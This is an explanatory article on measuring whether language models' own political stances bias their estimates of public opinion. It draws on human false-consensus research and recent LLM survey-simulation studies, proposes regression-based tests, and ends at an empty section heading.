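# Separating a language model's own stance from its predictions of other people's views

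## A model's own stance and the opinions it attributes to people

People put survey questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two ways. They can ask for the model's own view, as in "Should the government redistribute income from richer to poorer people?", or they can ask about the public, as in "What percentage of adults in this country think the government should redistribute income from richer to poorer people?" The first question is about the model's *own stance*, which is the answer it gives, or favours internally, when someone asks for its own view and assigns it no role. The answer to the second is an *attributed opinion*, which is the view the model says another person or group holds, or the share of people it says hold that view.

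A good poll could check a model's estimate of public opinion, but not the model's own stance. Someone who asks for such an estimate, perhaps a market researcher or a campaign worker who wants a rough figure before paying for a survey, wants a fact about the public. Suppose that 45% of adults favour redistribution, and that a model which also favours it puts the figure at 60%. Asking again will not expose the error, because the answer is slanted the same way each time. Asking about twenty related policies may produce twenty errors in the same political direction, which averaging will not cancel out. A user who shares the model's stance has even less reason to doubt the figure. Because a few models serve a very large number of people, many users would get the same distorted picture of public opinion.

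*Projection* is the influence of one's own stance on the opinions one attributes to others, whether or not the resulting estimates are correct.

### Where the two answers come from

Developers first train a model on a very large body of human writing. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. The writing includes arguments for and against redistribution, as well as newspaper reports of polls about it. After this stage, the model has no single view. Given the opening of a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian blog post, it will continue with arguments that fit that text.

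Developers then train the model further on example conversations and ratings of its replies, until it answers by default as a helpful assistant with a fairly constant character. On contested questions, the assistant may lean towards one answer, or it may decline to choose while its next-word probabilities still favour one side. "Stance" here means a pattern of answers that stays stable when the question is reworded. The term does not imply that the model experiences anything or holds convictions as a person does.

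The same network produces both a model's own stance and its predictions of other people's views. Pretraining favours keeping the two separate, because a model that attributed the same opinion to every author would predict text badly. Later training pushes the network towards answering as one character, which may also change its predictions of what other people think. Researchers can test whether this happens using methods that borrow heavily from half a century of research on people.

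### The false consensus effect in people

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories ending in a choice between two actions. In one, a professor lets the class vote on whether to write the term paper that will decide their grade individually or in teams of three that share a grade. The undergraduates first estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

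Students who preferred individual papers estimated that 67.4% of their peers would vote for individual papers, while students who preferred group papers estimated 45.9%. Both groups were judging the same population, but their estimates differed by 21.5 percentage points. All four stories produced a gap in this direction, averaging about 17 points.

The *false consensus effect* is the finding that people who choose an option estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. They don't have to overestimate how many others agree with them, although the name suggests it. Of the students who read the term-paper story, 80% chose individual papers. Both groups underestimated that share, and the students who projected their own preference for individual papers came closer to the truth. Ross and colleagues stressed this point with the example of a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers.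 He knows that few of his peers would join him, but he will still think the choice less odd than the rest of us do.

The effect also appeared outside hypothetical stories. In another of their experiments, students had to actually agree or refuse to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. When the board read "Repent", half of them agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of others would agree, and those who refused estimated 23.3%. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies that found a moderate effect overall. Researchers have since run a version of the experiment on language models.

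### Why projecting can be rational

If two groups give different estimates of the same number, at least one must be wrong, but neither has necessarily reasoned badly. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes revisited the Stanford data and argued that the students may have been doing sensible statistics. Each student had one piece of information about how people respond to the story, their own response, and even a sample of one is some evidence about the population. Dawes (1999) later explained this in terms of correlation. What is common in a population predicts what an individual does, and correlation is symmetric, so what an individual does is also evidence about what is common. Dawes complained that even some professors of psychology fail to understand this. When the individual is oneself, the inference has been called the "false consensus effect".

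If 70% of people hold some view and everyone guesses that most people agree with them, 70% of the guesses are right. The other 30% are wrong, but they had no way of knowing they were in the minority.

How large a gap can this argument justify? Bayesian statistics gives an exact answer once we describe what a person believed beforehand. A convenient description is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which behaves as though the person had already met a people who agree with a statement and b people who disagree. Before consulting their own opinion, they estimate the share who agree at a/(a + b). Their own opinion then counts as one more person:

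- someone who agrees estimates (a + 1)/(a + b + 1);
- someone who disagrees estimates a/(a + b + 1).

Subtracting the second from the first gives a justified gap of 1/(a + b + 1). The table lists this gap for four degrees of prior knowledge. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

| Prior belief | Estimate by someone who agrees | Estimate by someone who disagrees | Justified gap |
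|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 points |
| Beta(2, 2) | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| Beta(10, 10) | 52.4% | 47.6% | 4.8 points |
| Beta(100, 100) | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.5 points |

Only the sum a + b affects the gap. A person who starts from Beta(16, 4), and so expects about 80% agreement, should move by the same 4.8 points as one who starts from Beta(10, 10). A larger sum represents more prior knowledge about other people, so one's own opinion should count for less.

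By this measure, the 21.5 points in the term-paper story would be reasonable for students whose prior knowledge of their classmates amounted to fewer than four people. That seems low for undergraduates judging their peers, though few of them had probably faced this exact vote before. The 40 points for the "Repent" board are more than even a uniform prior would justify.

But a gap above 33 points does not prove irrationality, because people may start from a different prior. In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, Vanberg describes a model with two equally likely states of the world. In each state, most people, a share p, lean towards that state's typical action. If p is 0.8, someone who leans one way should believe with probability 0.8 that they are in the matching state, and should expect another person to lean the same way with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2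 = 0.68. Someone who leans the other way should put the probability that another person leans the first way at 0.32. So if students thought the campus was either mostly willing or mostly unwilling to wear the board, but didn't know which, their estimates could rationally differ by 36 points.

This explanation is less convincing for everyday shopping. The research blog Data Colada describes a survey in which people who had bought laundry detergent estimated that 69% of others had too, while those who hadn't estimated 29%. The true figure was 42%. Most adults know roughly how often a household runs out of detergent, so their priors should be narrow and the 40-point gap should be much smaller.

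In all such comparisons, the formula also assumes that the two camps began with the same prior belief. If people who agree with a statement have spent their lives among others who agree, their estimates will differ from the other camp's because of that experience as well as their own opinion.

Whether people rely too much on their own views when predicting others' also depends on how well they use other information. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of one of three targets: the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their own spouse. Hoch then calculated how much weight each person should have given their own position, and found that 65% had given it too little. Giving it too much weight was common only for the most distant target. 63% of those predicting consumers did so, compared with 16% of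 those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Hoch's explanation was that people had trouble identifying and consistently using other information about the target, which left their own attitude as the best guide they had.

The sample-of-one argument applies poorly to a language model. A model's stance is not a random draw from the public, because a company's training choices helped to shape it. A model has also read far more about what people think than any Stanford undergraduate. If what it has read about an issue is worth a thousand survey respondents, a change in its own stance justifies moving its estimate of public opinion by only a tenth of a percentage point. It is less clear how far the argument applies to questions that nobody has polled, since a stance learned largely from human writing may carry some information about humans. But on familiar political questions,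 Dawes's argument would not justify a shift of 10 or 20 points in a model's estimate of the public when its own stance changes.

### Projection when people know about others

A better way to test whether people reason badly is to give them information about others and check whether the gap shrinks as it should, since the size of the gap cannot settle the question. Krueger and Clement (1994) set out to do this in three experiments in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*.

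In the first, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated the percentage of adults who would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who did not, although only 19 of the 40 differences passed a strict significance test. To separate error from reasonable inference, Krueger and Clement subtracted the true percentage from each estimate and checked whether each student's errors leaned toward that student's own answers. On average they did, with a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the students' answers and their raw estimates was higher, at 0.35, which suggests that much of ordinary projection is harmless.

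Some of the students had read an explanation of the bias and a request to avoid it. Some saw the true figure after each estimate, and some had both. None of this reliably reduced the correlation. Seeing the true figures cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19, but the remaining errors still leaned towards the students' own views.

Projection also accounted for almost all of the little accuracy the students' estimates had. The correlation between estimated and true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. The students also did not know when to rely on their own opinions, since those with typical opinions projected no more than those with unusual ones.

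The second experiment gave each of 97 students the answer of one other person, supposedly picked at random from a database, to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". A student's own answer and a stranger's are each a sample of one and should count equally, but in the students' final estimates their own answer made a difference of about 21 points and the stranger's about 9.5. Students readily assumed that the stranger would project their own answer onto others about as much as the students had just done themselves, yet they barely revised their own estimates.

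In their third experiment, Krueger and Clement had students read about the original sandwich-board study and estimate how many people had agreed to wear the sign. The students then imagined learning that one participant had agreed, then three, then 20, with no refusals. With no information about others, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates 19.76 points higher than those who would not. After they imagined 20 participants agreeing, the gap was still 14.89 points.

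Someone who starts from a uniform prior and sees k of n people agree should estimate the rate of agreement as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Krueger and Clement compared the estimates for 20 agreements out of 20 and 19 out of 20, and calculated that they should differ by 4.55 points. Counting the student's own choice as a twenty-first observation reduces this difference to 1/23, or 4.3 points. The observed difference was more than three times as large.

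Egocentricity explains only part of the error. After 20 agreements in a row, the formula gives about 95% as the share of willing students. The students who would have worn the sign said 67%, and the others said 52%. Another group imagined drawing chips from an urn, and after 20 blue draws their average estimate was also too low, at 84%. People seem to learn too little from samples in general, which gives their own choice too much influence. The students may also have doubted a story in which everyone they happened to meet had agreed.

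Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, had groups of 16 people make simple choices between two options and paid them for accurately estimating each other's choices. In half of the rounds, participants saw what some of the others had actually chosen before estimating the choices of the rest. In those rounds, they gave their own choice too little weight, the reverse of what Krueger and Clement had found.

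*The False Consensus Effect*, a follow-up by Engelmann and Strobel (2004), suggests why the results differ. Participants in Bonn were in groups of four. Each decided whether their group should play a lottery, then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had chosen to play. An exactly correct estimate earned 15 euros. Some participants were told how many members of their own group had chosen the lottery, and their estimates leaned away from their own choice in all but one group. Others saw only their own winnings, from which they could have worked out that number with a little arithmetic, and their estimates leaned towards their own choice in every group. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that people fail to process information that takes effort to retrieve, and that egocentricity is not the underlying cause.

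Their experiments are evidence against Krueger and Clement's subtitle, which calls the bias "ineradicable". But people who have to guess what the public thinks seldom have the other answers on a screen in front of them, so the conditions under which projection returned are probably the more common ones. Poll results that a user pastes into a model's prompt differ in a similar way from those in its training data.

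### Whom projection misleads

Elected politicians have strong reasons to judge the public correctly. For *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion* (2023), Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues interviewed 866 of them in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Each politician gave an opinion on eight or nine policy proposals, on topics such as immigration and redistribution, and estimated what percentage of the public or of their own party's voters supported each one. Surveys of citizens from about the same time supplied the true figures.

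The politicians projected their own opinions onto others, most strongly onto their own voters. They estimated support among those voters to be about 24 points higher when they totally agreed with a proposal than when they totally disagreed.

To measure the harm from projection, Sevenans and colleagues counted how often politicians put the majority on the wrong side of an issue. When judging the general public, politicians who agreed with the majority made this mistake 19% of the time, compared with 39% for those who disagreed. For their own party's voters, the figures were 14% and 48%. Projection pulls estimates towards a politician's own side, so it helps those in the majority identify it correctly and misleads those outside it, though it can still cause someone in the majority to overstate its size. Because politicians agreed with the public more often than not, assuming agreement was more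 accurate overall. Estimates that placed the public on the politician's own side were wrong 24% of the time, compared with 49% for estimates that placed it on the other side.

This explains a puzzling result from an experiment by Pereira (2020), which Sevenans and colleagues describe. Warning politicians about projection led them to project less, but their estimates became no more accurate, apparently because they began to assume disagreement where there was none. Telling a model to set its own views aside might likewise fail to improve its forecasts.

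A survey taken at one time cannot prove whether politicians' own views influence their estimates of public opinion or the reverse. Some politicians may adopt the views they believe their voters hold, which would produce the same association. Sevenans and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because they see little reason why a mistaken idea of public opinion would keep influencing a politician's own views, but they acknowledge that their data cannot rule it out. Researchers who study language models can test for influence more directly by deliberately changing a model's stance and checking whether its estimates of other people's views change too.

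Researchers also need questions on which the model's own stance differs from the majority view. Where the two coincide, a model that merely repeats its own opinion and a model that has learned the poll results will name the same majority. In *Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*, Welborn, Gunter and colleagues scanned students' brains while the students estimated their peers' attitudes. They used only issues on which each student stood at least 15 points from the student average on a 100-point scale. On any other issue, they could not have told whether a student was projecting or estimating accurately.

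## Correlations between a model's own answers and its predictions

The simplest way to look for projection in a language model is to ask it about the same list of contested statements twice. In one set of conversations, the researcher asks for the model's own view of each statement without assigning it a role. In a separate set, the researcher asks what percentage of some population agrees with each statement. The conversations have to be separate because a model that has its earlier answer in context may adjust its second answer to match. The researcher then correlates the two sets of answers across the statements.

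Researchers can score the model's own answer as 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree." For a finer measure, they can ask many times and record the share of runs in which the model agrees. If the model declines to choose, they can instead use the probabilities it assigns to each answer option as its next word (its log-probability distribution). For the prediction, they can ask the model what percentage of the population agrees or have it answer as a typical member of that population.

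### Studies that come close

Few researchers have published this exact test on opinions. Most have collected only the model's own answers or only its predictions, or have collected both for another purpose.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, came closest to measuring the correlation between a model's own answers and its predictions. They gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. ChatGPT answered first with no role, then as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They repeated each version 100 times in random order, averaged the answers, and regressed the default averages on the averages for each role. ChatGPT's default answers correlated positively with those it gave as a Democrat. In versions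 of the test for Brazil and the United Kingdom, they correlated positively with those it gave as a supporter of Lula and of the Labour Party.

Motoki and colleagues tried to measure ChatGPT's own stance by comparing its own answers with those it gave when impersonating others. The association between its own answers and its answers as a Democrat could mean that it shares Democrats' views, but the same association would appear if ChatGPT had based the Democrat's answers on its own. Distinguishing these explanations requires answers from real Democrats, which the comparison did not include.

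In a follow-up, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had GPT-4 answer 19 questions from a Pew Research Center survey as an average American. The prompt told it not to give ChatGPT's own opinions. They compared GPT-4's answers and the average answers of real Americans with those of the left-wing and right-wing people in Pew's sample. Both sets of answers followed the left-wing answers, but neither followed the right-wing answers at all closely. When the left-wing average rose by 10 points on a 100-point scale from one question to another, GPT-4's answer rose by about 7.5 points and the real American average by about 4.5.

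The correlations point in the opposite direction from the slopes. The share of variance explained was 54% for GPT-4's average American and 63% for the real one, giving correlations with the left-wing answers of 0.73 and 0.80. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that GPT-4 made the public slightly less like the left than it is. The slopes are the better guide here, although with 19 questions their standard errors (0.16 and 0.07) leave the size of the difference uncertain. The comparison also lacks GPT-4's own answers, so it cannot show whether the exaggeration came from GPT-4's stance.

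Measuring a correlation also requires the model's own answers to vary. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes how several models voted on 47 proposals, first as particular members of the parliament and then when told only that they were a helpful assistant. As assistants, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B each voted in favor of all but four proposals, and Llama 3 8B voted in favor of all but one. Any correlation between a model's own votes and those of its simulated members would depend on these few "no" votes, or on just one for Llama 3 8B.

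Projection can also be tested with exam questions, which have right and wrong answers, unlike opinion questions. A model that projects its own difficulties should expect students to struggle with the questions it gets wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) measures the probability that a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. The probability was about 0.55 for most models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper interprets this as a failure of self-awareness, because the models could not foresee their own mistakes. It also means that a model's own mistakes were only weakly related to how hard it expected students to find the questions.

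*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports a similar test with people. Its 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's. The researchers described each person's choices and predictions with the same eight parameters, then correlated the two sets across people. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant. But with 73 people, a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be significant at the usual threshold, even before correcting for the eight tests, so the experiment could easily have missed modest projection.

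That test compares people with each other. A researcher could compare models in the same way, by asking many of them about one statement and checking whether those that agree with it predict more public support for it than those that disagree. Ross and colleagues used this design with students. It needs no poll, because every model estimates the same number. However, it is hard to find enough models on each side. Models also differ in much besides their stances, and a more capable model might both hold a different view and predict poll results more accurately.

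Suitable data for testing one model across many items may already exist. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and three other models 101 questions, both with no role and as forecasts. They measured the distance between the answers but did not correlate them.

### Why a high correlation proves little

Suppose actual support for four policies is 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%, and a model agrees with the first two and rejects the others. Even if it predicts all four figures perfectly, its predictions correlate with its own answers at 0.95, because it sides with the majority each time. Now suppose its stance shifts each prediction 8 points towards its own side, giving 78%, 68%, 32% and 22%. The correlation rises only to 0.98. A reader who saw only one of these correlations could not tell whether the model was projecting.

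Subtracting the actual figures from the predictions distinguishes the two cases. The perfect predictions have no errors. The pushed predictions are 8 points too high wherever the model agrees and 8 points too low wherever it disagrees, so the correlation between its own answers and its errors is exactly 1. Krueger and Clement did the same subtraction when they tested students.

A regression does the job more flexibly. The researcher fits

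prediction = c + b × actual + g × own answer

where the own answer is 1 or 0. The constant c allows for a general tendency to guess high or low, and b measures how closely the predictions follow actual support. The weight g is the number of points by which predictions rise when the model agrees with a policy rather than rejecting it, if actual support is the same. It is 0 for the perfect predictions and 16 for the pushed ones, because agreeing adds 8 points and disagreeing takes away 8.

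The two measures can disagree when a model misjudges the size of majorities for reasons unrelated to its stance. Some forecasters make predictions that are too close to 50%, while others make predictions that are too far from it. The table adds these errors to the example.

| Predictions for the four policies | Own answers and predictions | Own answers and errors | Weight g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: 70, 60, 40, 30 | 0.95 | no errors | 0 |
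| Pushed: 78, 68, 32, 22 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Too cautious: 60, 55, 45, 40 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Too cautious and pushed: 68, 63, 37, 32 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Exaggerated: 90, 70, 30, 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The error correlation makes the cautious model appear to lean away from its own views and the exaggerating model appear to project its views strongly, although neither model's stance influences its predictions. The regression avoids both mistakes because b accounts for the caution or exaggeration. The error correlation is reliable on its own only when the predictions are about as spread out as the real figures.

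Both measures require signed errors, but evaluations of forecasts often discard the signs. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had GPT-4o mini predict how 20 demographic groups would answer 84 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They scored each prediction by its absolute distance from the real answers. That kind of scoring would not distinguish the pushed predictions in the example, which are off by 8 points on each policy, from predictions that miss by 8 points in random directions.

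However, their choice of groups would suit a test for projection very well. The groups run from very liberal to very conservative, so on most questions some will share the model's stance and others will reject it. That would weaken the correlation between the model's own answers and actual support. A strong correlation makes g hard to estimate. In the four-policy example, the correlation is 0.95, which makes the standard error of g about three times as large as it would be if the two were unrelated. If the model had instead agreed with the policies that have 70% and 40% support, the standard error would be a third as large.

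The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many questions a researcher needs. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions, the model agrees with half of them, and its predictions scatter by 10 points for unrelated reasons. The standard error of g is 2.3 points if the model's own answers and actual support correlate at 0.5, and 6.3 points if they correlate at 0.95. A weight of 6 points could be distinguished from noise in the first case but not in the second. Asking about 20 groups provides less than 20 times the evidence, because the model has only one stance on each question.

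Economists have estimated a human counterpart of g. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made choices in a series of problems and predicted what an AI system would choose in them. For each problem, the researchers regressed the predictions on people's own choices. Everyone was predicting the same AI's choice, so the correct answer did not vary and could not produce an association. The researchers also regressed predictions for one problem about dividing money on people's choices in other problems, some about dividing money and some about risk. A similar test for a model could use its stance on an unrelated policy as a placebo. If a model's view on gun control predicted its errors in predicting people's views on farm subsidies as well as its own view on farm subsidies did, the cause would be broader than projection of its answer about farm subsidies.

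### How stable a model's own answers are

All of this assumes accurate measurement of the model's stance. Random errors in the model's own answers shrink the estimate of g. If rewording a statement flips a fifth of the answers, and the answers are otherwise unrelated to actual support, a true weight of 16 will be estimated as 9.6.

Such flips do occur, at least in older models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect support from society, but took the opposite side on a differently framed World Values Survey item about government assistance.

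When researchers average over many questions, they usually find that models lean left. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on political statements in German and English, and found that the larger models were consistently further left than the smaller ones. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT had no information about a person, its answers most resembled those it gave to people whose earlier statements leaned left.

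A model's political lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to other policy questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models' agreement with members fell steadily from the political left to the right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77. This pattern did not hold when Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Two of them voted "no" on between 83% and 94% of the referenda, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A study of referendum forecasts that used Smartvote answers as the model's "own answer" would therefore measure the wrong stance. Researchers should ask for the model's own answer and its forecast on the same item, in the same words.

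In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found even more variation within models. They compared 43 models with members of Congress on 1,221 bills, with Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases and with American voters on 46 survey questions. Most models looked moderate overall, but often only because strongly partisan positions in opposite directions averaged out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

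This inconsistency is useful for studying projection. If a model leaned left on everything and overestimated support for every left-wing policy, a single cause affecting all its answers could explain both. If its forecasts erred to the left where it leaned left and to the right where it leaned right, a general slant would not be enough to explain the errors. Aldahoul and colleagues caution, however, that a model has no single underlying ideology, only patterns of answers that depend on its role and instructions. They told their models to answer as a legislator, a justice or a voter, though leaving out the role did little to change their main conclusions. For the correlation test, the model's own answers should come from prompts with no role, because an answer given as "a US voter" is already partly a prediction about voters.

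### Other reasons the answers may resemble each other

Even a well-measured g above zero does not show that a model's stance influenced its predictions. Something else may have shaped both.

The most obvious candidate for a common cause is the model's training text. If supporters of a carbon tax write far more about it online than opponents do, a model trained on that writing might both favour the tax and overestimate its popularity, without either causing the other. The regression would still give a positive g. The same problem arises with people who have spent their lives among like-minded others.

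A researcher could control for the slant of the training text by measuring it and adding it to the regression. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses GPT-5.4 mini to label training documents as supporting or opposing each of eight policy positions, then divides the difference between the two counts by their sum to get a score from −1 to 1. If g stayed the same after this score was added for each question, the slant of the documents would be a less likely explanation. The labels contain errors, with a precision of 85% on environmental protection but 69% on law and order, so adding the score would remove only part of the slant's influence. Computing the score also requires access to the training data, which the companies behind the best-known models do not publish.

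Another control is to compare a model's predictions with a second model's own answers. If model A's predictions follow A's own answers more closely than they follow model B's answers, that is some evidence that A is projecting. This works only where the two models disagree, which limits its use with the 66 models that lean the same way on Smartvote. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), on using several models to place political actors on a scale, raises the related worry that models trained on overlapping text may share a starting assumption, in which case their agreement can hide a common error.

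A model's answering habits can also make its predictions resemble its own answers. A model that tends to say "yes" will agree with many statements and predict that many other people do too. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) describes simulated respondents who, on half of the questions tested, kept producing claims that agreed with the survey question whatever their age, sex or education. This may be partly because later training makes some models harder to move from their default answers.

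Researchers can correct for a yes-saying habit with an old, simple method: asking about each policy in both directions, such as "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should not rise". Leaving aside people with no opinion, the two predicted percentages should add up to 100. If a model predicts 60% for the first and 50% for the second, the extra 10 points come from the habit, and subtracting 5 from each prediction gives an estimate of 55% in favour. The same correction applies to the model's own answers.

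#### Knowledge that the simulated person would lack

A persona's answers may also resemble the model's own because both draw on the same facts. For example, a model playing a shopper who has never heard of a certain food supplement may know that the supplement has a good reputation, and may rate it highly both in its own voice and in the shopper's. This would look like the model projecting its opinion onto the shopper, but the similarity would come from knowledge that the shopper is supposed to lack.

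Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, call this knowledge leakage and measure it by pairing each obscure real item with an invented twin that has a similar name. The twin of psyllium husk, a source of dietary fibre, was "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any twin that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. The same persona rated both the real item and its twin on a scale from 1 to 7. If the persona knew nothing about either, the two ratings should be similar on average, apart from any effect of the names.

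In the main condition, the personas were told that they had never heard of the item, but they still rated 88 real items with favourable reputations 0.32 points above the items' twins. The gap appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.19 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Asking the personas directly whether they knew the real item would not have exposed the problem. Lee and colleagues asked this 96 times with each of two models, and the persona never claimed to know it.

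For 90 items with unfavourable reputations, the average gap was close to zero, but it differed greatly between kinds of product. Personas rated real household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points below their twins, which suggests that the facts leaked into the ratings. They rated real brands with bad records 0.63 points above invented ones. For brands, a familiar name seems to have raised ratings regardless of what the model had learned about the company.

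The twins are imperfect controls. With no persona, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, so the invented names still carried hints. The study had no human comparison either, and a real shopper who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb.

A study of opinions could adapt the method by inventing a bill with the same provisions as a real one but an unfamiliar name. If a persona with no interest in politics supported the real bill more than the invented one, the model's knowledge of the real bill would be a likely reason. This control is mainly for personas, because a model forecasting what the whole public thinks should use everything it knows, including the polls.

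#### Errors that a simulated user shares with the model it tests

Developers sometimes test a chatbot on simulated users, which are themselves language models. If a simulated voter and the chatbot both overestimate support for the same policies, the voter will rate the chatbot's description of public opinion as accurate even though it is wrong.

Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error models have in common in *Wrong Together*. Six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, answered 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the resulting percentages with real survey results and found that the six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two-thirds of this shared variance, or 38% of the total, was the same in every country.

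If models projected their own stances, we would expect the same error for Japan, Kenya and Poland, because a model's stance doesn't change with the country in the question. If all six models leaned the same way, their projections would be part of this common error. The common error would also include the effects of anything else that influences every country's predictions alike, such as a slant in the training text or a habit of saying "yes". Zerhoudi did not ask the models for their own answers, which would show whether the common errors lean towards the models' stances.

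This control uses human data, which need not come from the population of interest. Zerhoudi calculated the average error on each answer option in seven of the countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The mean error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting the average errors from other questions made the predictions worse, so the improvement came from information specific to each question.

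Comparing countries also helps, because subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes any error common to both. If a model overestimates support for a policy by 8 points in both France and Turkey, its estimate of the difference between them is still correct. The average error was 16.6 points for differences between countries, compared with 19.9 for single countries, so much of the error remained. Disagreement among the six models was also a better warning of a bad estimate for differences than for single countries, because an error that all the models share doesn't show up as disagreement.

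### Predicting that other people project

Some studies use the language of projection for a different ability. A model may use its knowledge of the false consensus effect in people to predict what they believe about each other. This requires a correct theory of human psychology, which a model could have without its own stance influencing its predictions.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether models can predict what people think others would do. They used a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries, which asked whether people would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change and how many others in their country they thought would do so. On average, people underestimated the share of others who were willing by about 29 percentage points. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models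 to predict the answer to the second question for each country. The fullest prompt included the country's name, facts about its population, economy and climate, and the share of people who had said they were willing to pay.

Regressing the public's guesses on all these facts gave a weight of 0.79 on people's own willingness. This means a country one standard deviation above average in willingness would be 0.79 standard deviations above average in how willing its people thought others were. Powdthavee and Geiger then ran the same regression on each model's predictions. The table gives these weights, along with the models' average errors when they had only the country's name and when they also had the willingness figure.

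| | Weight on people's own willingness | Error with name only | Error with name and willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.79 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 7.56 points | 5.35 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 | 8.12 points | 5.35 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 8.99 points | 13.82 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 13.0 points | 14.89 points |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave willingness the same weight as the public did. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it more weight, as if people's beliefs about others followed the truth more closely than they do. The standard errors on these weights are between 0.03 and 0.09, so the size of the excess is somewhat uncertain. The effect on accuracy is clearer. Information about how many people were willing improved the predictions of Claude and Llama but raised GPT-4o mini's error by almost 5 points. With all the information, GPT-4o mini predicted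 that people would underestimate each other's willingness by only 15 points, about half the real figure.

To check that the models were reasoning from the figures and not remembering the survey, Powdthavee and Geiger gave countries with high willingness low figures, and vice versa. Errors rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Claude's rose by only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. This is surprising given its weight of 0.79, since a model that relied so heavily on willingness should have done much worse with the wrong figures. Swapping the countries' names made almost no difference to any of the models, so simple recall does not explain Claude's result either.

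Other researchers have tested whether simulated people make the mistakes that real people do. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) includes a reconstruction of the 1977 Stanford experiments with simulated students. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), Kang, Moon and colleagues gave models such as Llama 3.1 70B long life stories of invented Democrats and Republicans, then checked whether these personas misjudged the opposing party as real partisans do. In both cases, the simulation succeeds when it reproduces the human error. A false consensus effect in a persona may only reflect what the model has learned about people.

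The climate study could not have detected projection by the models. The "own willingness" in its regression is that of the people in each country, and nobody asked the models for their stance. Asking them would not have been enough, because a model has one stance on climate payments across all 125 predictions. Any influence from that stance would tend to shift the predictions for every country in the same direction, and a regression across countries would include that shift in the constant. GPT-4o mini and Gemini did overestimate how willing people think others are, by 13 to 15 points on average. A model might do that because it favoured such payments, or because it stayed too close to the willingness figure in its prompt. The second explanation seems likelier for GPT-4o mini, which did much worse once it had the figure. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to change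 the model's stance and ask about the same countries again.

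## Telling a model which option it has chosen

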